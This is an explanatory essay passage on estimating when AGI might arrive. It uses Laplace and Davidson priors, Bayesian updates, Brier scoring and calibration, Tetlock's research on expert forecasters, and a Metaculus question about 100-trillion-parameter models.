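1 ÷ (A + n).

The number A represents how hard the problem looked before anyone tried. The chance of success in the first year is 1/A, so a large A means you expected a long wait from the start.

Setting A to 2 gives a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how sure we should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. For AGI, this rule implies a 50% chance of success in the first year of research and 91% within ten years. Davidson thought this far too optimistic, since ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. The result also depends on an arbitrary choice of how long each attempt lasts. If it is a month instead of a year, the ten-year figure rises to 99%.

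Davidson preferred A = 300 and considered anything from 100 to 1,000 reasonable. He based this on comparisons with other projects and inventions. For example, he listed 11 ambitious goals that scientists had achieved, which took a median of 75 years. He called all these comparisons fairly weak. His list also leaves out goals that nobody has reached.

To get the chance of success over k years, multiply together the chances of failing in each year and subtract the result from 1. Most of the terms cancel, leaving

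k ÷ (A + n + k − 1).

By the end of 2026, n is 70.

| Starting assumption | Within 5 years | Within 20 years | Within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 2 (Laplace) | 7% | 22% | 58% |
| A = 100 | 3% | 11% | 37% |
| A = 300 (Davidson's central value) | 1% | 5% | 21% |
| A = 1,000 | 0.5% | 2% | 9% |

Past failure explains surprisingly little of the low figures in the bottom rows. At A = 300, 70 failed years reduce the yearly chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370, so it was already nearly as low in 1956. Davidson makes the same point about his own forecasts. To get less than about a 5% chance of AGI by 2036 with his method, someone would have had to expect, before the research began, that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

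Counting calendar years is also questionable, because far more people work on AI now than in 1960. Davidson tried counting researchers' work and computing power instead. His central estimate for 2036 was 4% when he counted years, 8% when he counted work and 15% when he counted computing power. The last two were higher because both inputs were growing fast, so the next decade would contain more attempts. His overall figure was 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

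None of these estimates use evidence about how good AI has become. Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and got a yearly note listing the effort spent on AI and confirming that AGI didn't exist yet. That person would give the same estimate whether the best AI of 2026 was a chess program or a system that proves famous conjectures. In 2021 Davidson thought ignoring this evidence made his near-term figures too high, since the best AI was nowhere near AGI, but by now it probably makes them too low.

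Evidence of progress should update the prior by Bayes' rule, like any other evidence. Suppose AI as capable as today's is ten times as likely in a world where AGI arrives within 20 years as in one where it doesn't. Then Davidson's 5% becomes 35%, and Laplace's 22% becomes 74%. The gap between the two estimates shrinks from a factor of more than four to about two. If the evidence were much stronger, the choice of prior would hardly matter.

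The factor of ten is invented, and optimists and sceptics should be arguing about its size. AI agents that finish a day's software work are evidence for a higher factor, while the failure of recent models on Epoch AI's research tasks is evidence for a lower one. With a factor of three, the 5% would rise only to 14%.

### Scoring a forecaster

A speaker's past forecasts are the best evidence for how likely they are to make a claim when it is false. The Brier score is the squared gap between a forecast and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. It becomes useful when averaged over many forecasts. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25, so a forecaster with any skill should score lower than that on questions that could go either way.

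A calibration table shows where the errors come from. This one is for an imaginary forecaster with 30 results.

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Came true | Share that came true | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 7 | 70% | 0.25 |
| 60% | 10 | 6 | 60% | 0.24 |
| 20% | 10 | 2 | 20% | 0.16 |
| All | 30 | 15 | 50% | 0.22 |

She is perfectly calibrated at 60% and 20% but overconfident at 90%. Seven of the forecasts in the top row score 0.01 each and three score 0.81, for an average of 0.25. She would have scored the same on these questions by saying 50% every time, and a better 0.21 by saying 70%. Ten forecasts are too few to prove that she is overconfident, though, since a perfectly calibrated person would get seven or fewer right about 7% of the time.

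Calibration isn't enough by itself. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, give the example of a city where half the days are rainy and a weather forecaster who puts the chance of rain at 50% every morning. This forecaster is perfectly calibrated and no help to anyone deciding whether to take an umbrella. The missing skill is resolution, which means separating the events that will happen from those that won't. The Brier score rewards both:

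Brier score = calibration error + uncertainty − resolution.

For the imaginary forecaster, this is roughly 0.013 + 0.250 − 0.047. She can't change the uncertainty term, which depends only on how often the events happen. Correcting her overconfidence would improve her score by at most 0.013, so she should spend most of her effort learning more about the questions.

If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it no chance gets a Brier score of 1, only slightly worse than the 0.98 for one who gave it a 1% chance. Under a logarithmic score, the penalty is −ln(p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave the event, so the 1% forecast gets a penalty of 4.6 and the 0% forecast gets an infinite one.

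### What Tetlock found about confident experts

Hardly anyone had kept such scores for political experts until Philip Tetlock began collecting their forecasts in the 1980s. He eventually gathered 28,000 from 284 experts, according to the Long Now Foundation (2007). He typically asked how likely each of three outcomes was, such as a government losing ground, keeping its position or growing stronger.

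Tetlock says in Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* that experts who were 90% confident were right about 70% of the time (the top row of the calibration table). Their confidence is still evidence. With three possible outcomes, the average outcome has a one-in-three chance, or odds of 1 to 2. The experts' "90%" raised those odds to 7 to 3, a likelihood ratio of about 4.7, which would turn a 5% prior into 20%. The ratio is probably lower for claims about human-level AI, because nobody has ever had feedback on a correct one.

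Collins's *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* reports that the experts Tetlock studied barely beat a forecaster who gave every outcome an equal chance, and lost to simple rules that extended the recent past. They did much better than a group of Berkeley undergraduates, which the popular comparison to chimpanzees throwing darts leaves out. They were no more accurate in their own fields than outside them, and subject knowledge raised their confidence more than their accuracy. Collins also reports the economist Bryan Caplan's objection that the questions were hard and the options sensible, so experts got no credit for knowing that absurd outcomes wouldn't happen.

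How people thought was the best guide to their accuracy. Tetlock called those who explain everything with one big idea hedgehogs, and those who draw on many smaller ones foxes. Foxes were better calibrated and had better resolution. When events surprised them, foxes revised their beliefs about 59% as far as Bayes' rule required, and hedgehogs 19%. If both should have lowered their confidence from 80% to 30%, the fox would stop at about 50% and the hedgehog at about 70%. Hedgehogs often explained a miss by saying that they had nearly been right, but almost nobody offered the same excuse to a rival who had predicted something that nearly happened.

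Hedgehogs also make better television guests. In Tetlock's example, a producer invites an expert who is sure there will be a coup in Saudi Arabia over one who thinks things will probably stay as they are. Viewers are therefore likely to hear confident predictions whether or not they are true, which adds to the other selection effects in AI timelines.

Foxes make mistakes too, especially when they imagine detailed scenarios. Tetlock asked some of his experts how likely Canada was to break up, then split the question into scenarios with their own elections and referendums. Their probabilities added up to 100% for the simple question, but for the scenarios they added up to 158% on average and 209% among foxes. Each scenario seemed plausible once they had pictured it. A month-by-month account of how AI might take over research can probably seem too likely to a reader for the same reason, even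 if it was written carefully.

Forecasters can learn to do better. Moore and colleagues analysed 494,552 forecasts of world events from a later tournament, in which people answered precise questions that usually resolved within a year and saw their scores regularly. On average they were 65.4% confident and right 63.3% of the time. An hour of training roughly halved overconfidence among people working alone. But events that people called certain happened only 84% of the time, while events they put at 95% happened 90% of the time. Extreme forecasts did worst when people made them early in the period a question was open, and a forecast about AI in 2046 is very early. People's self-rated expertise on a question did not reliably predict their accuracy.

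There is much less evidence on forecasts over decades. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored forecasts that people had made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists had an average Brier score (lower is better) of 0.034 when forecasting which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, compared with 0.057 for non-specialists. Expertise made no real difference when forecasting which borders would change, where specialists scored 0.097 and non-specialists 0.092. The study had only 15 nuclear specialists, and 65% of all forecasts were zero, partly because the scale had no option between 0% and 10%.

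AI resembles both subjects in some ways. A data center, like a reactor, takes years to build and is hard to hide, so specialists should be able to predict computing power fairly well. But nobody knows what human-level AI requires, whereas everyone in 1988 knew what a bomb required because several countries had built one. This suggests trusting specialists more about when AI will pass the brain in computing power than about when it will pass humans in ability.

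### Testing a brain-size claim

In February 2020, Barnett (2020) asked forecasters on Metaculus, *Will a 100 trillion parameter deep learning model be trained before 2026?* The popular argument uses 100 trillion as its figure for the brain. Forecasters gave such a model a 90% chance, and the question resolved as Yes in March 2022. This was an excellent forecast by the usual standards, so it is a good one to examine.

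| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Measure | Parameters in a trained deep-learning model, at least 100 trillion |
| Deadline | Before 2026 |
| Stated probability | 90% |
| Weakest input | What counts as "trained", and whether sparse models count |
| Record and interests | 203 forecasters, whom Metaculus ranks by accuracy |
| What would prove it wrong | No such model by the deadline |

The forecast passes most of the tests, and a 90% forecast of an event that happened scores 0.01. How impressive that is depends on when the forecasters said 90%. Metaculus lets people revise their answers while a question is open, and giving 90% in 2020 would have taken much more foresight than giving it the week before the answer came out.

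The weakest input matters more. That question probably resolved Yes because of BaGuaLu, the supercomputer project that had room for a sparse model of 174 trillion parameters but no useful model of that size. Metaculus' *Will a dense machine learning model with at least 100 trillion parameters* (2023) had the same number and deadline but required the model to use all its parameters at once. Its 35 forecasters gave this a 28% chance, and no developer is known to have trained such a model in time, so adding the word "dense" almost certainly changed the outcome from Yes to No.

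The forecast's success was almost no evidence about when human-level AI would arrive. BaGuaLu would have been about as likely to exist in 2022 whether human-level AI was five years away or 50, so the likelihood ratio was close to 1. A claim can pass every test on the list and still be about a different threshold from the one the reader is asking about.

Many older forecasts can't be scored as right or wrong. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* quotes one from 1980, which said that the world's population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. The real figure was about 6.1 billion. Demographers would call that close, but the forecast gave no range or probability, so nobody can say whether it was right.

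### Does past failure justify dismissal?

The case for ignoring new AI timelines is that people have predicted human-level AI for 70 years, and every prediction whose date has passed was wrong. Today's forecasters, like earlier ones, extend trends, guess at what the brain does, and often have something to sell. If nobody could tell the good predictions from the bad ones in 1970, there is little reason to think we can now.

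Much of this is fair as a judgment of the people making the predictions. A long run of failed claims from similar people, on similar grounds, is a reason to set the likelihood ratio close to 1. But a ratio of 1 leaves your prior unchanged, and even Davidson's central prior gives AGI a one-in-20 chance within 20 years before counting any progress. AI Impacts concluded in 2015 that AI predictions are probably less reliable than many other kinds of prediction but could still be fairly informative.

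Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, calls the bad version of the argument the "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy". It starts from the true premise that no forecast is certain, and concludes that life will carry on as normal. Alexander credits Yudkowsky with the reply that a flawed forecast can be wrong in either direction, so human-level AI could also come sooner than it implies. His main example is Cotra's model, which did fail, as its critics said it could, but its largest known error was an input that made its predicted date too late.

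This reply is correct, though it doesn't show that AI will come early. Doubting a forecast moves you towards whatever you would believe without it. Suppose someone puts AGI within 20 years at 1%, and you think there is a 20% chance that their reasoning is worthless. If you would otherwise use Laplace's 22%, your estimate becomes

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 22% = 5%.

Now suppose someone else is 95% sure of AGI within five years, and you think there is an 80% chance their reasoning is worthless. If your estimate would otherwise be 1%, it becomes about 20%. Doubting the reasoning raised the first forecast and lowered the second, because both started close to certainty. So anyone who says nobody can predict AI can't also be 99% sure that AGI won't arrive.

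Alexander advises treating forecasts as small updates that turn near-total uncertainty into partial uncertainty. The researcher's prediction that moved you from 20% to 29% is an update of about the right size. A 29% chance may still be enough to act on, since people insure their houses against fires that are far less likely.

Dismissing AGI is harder to defend over long horizons. Tetlock and colleagues point out that small yearly risks add up faster than most people expect. If an event has the same chance f of happening each year, its chance of happening within T years is 1 − (1 − f)ᵀ, so 1% a year becomes 63% over a century. Someone who is 90% sure that AGI won't arrive within 100 years is in effect claiming a chance of about 0.1% a year. That is less than half the 0.27% that Davidson's central prior gives for next year, after accounting for 70 years of failure to build AGI.
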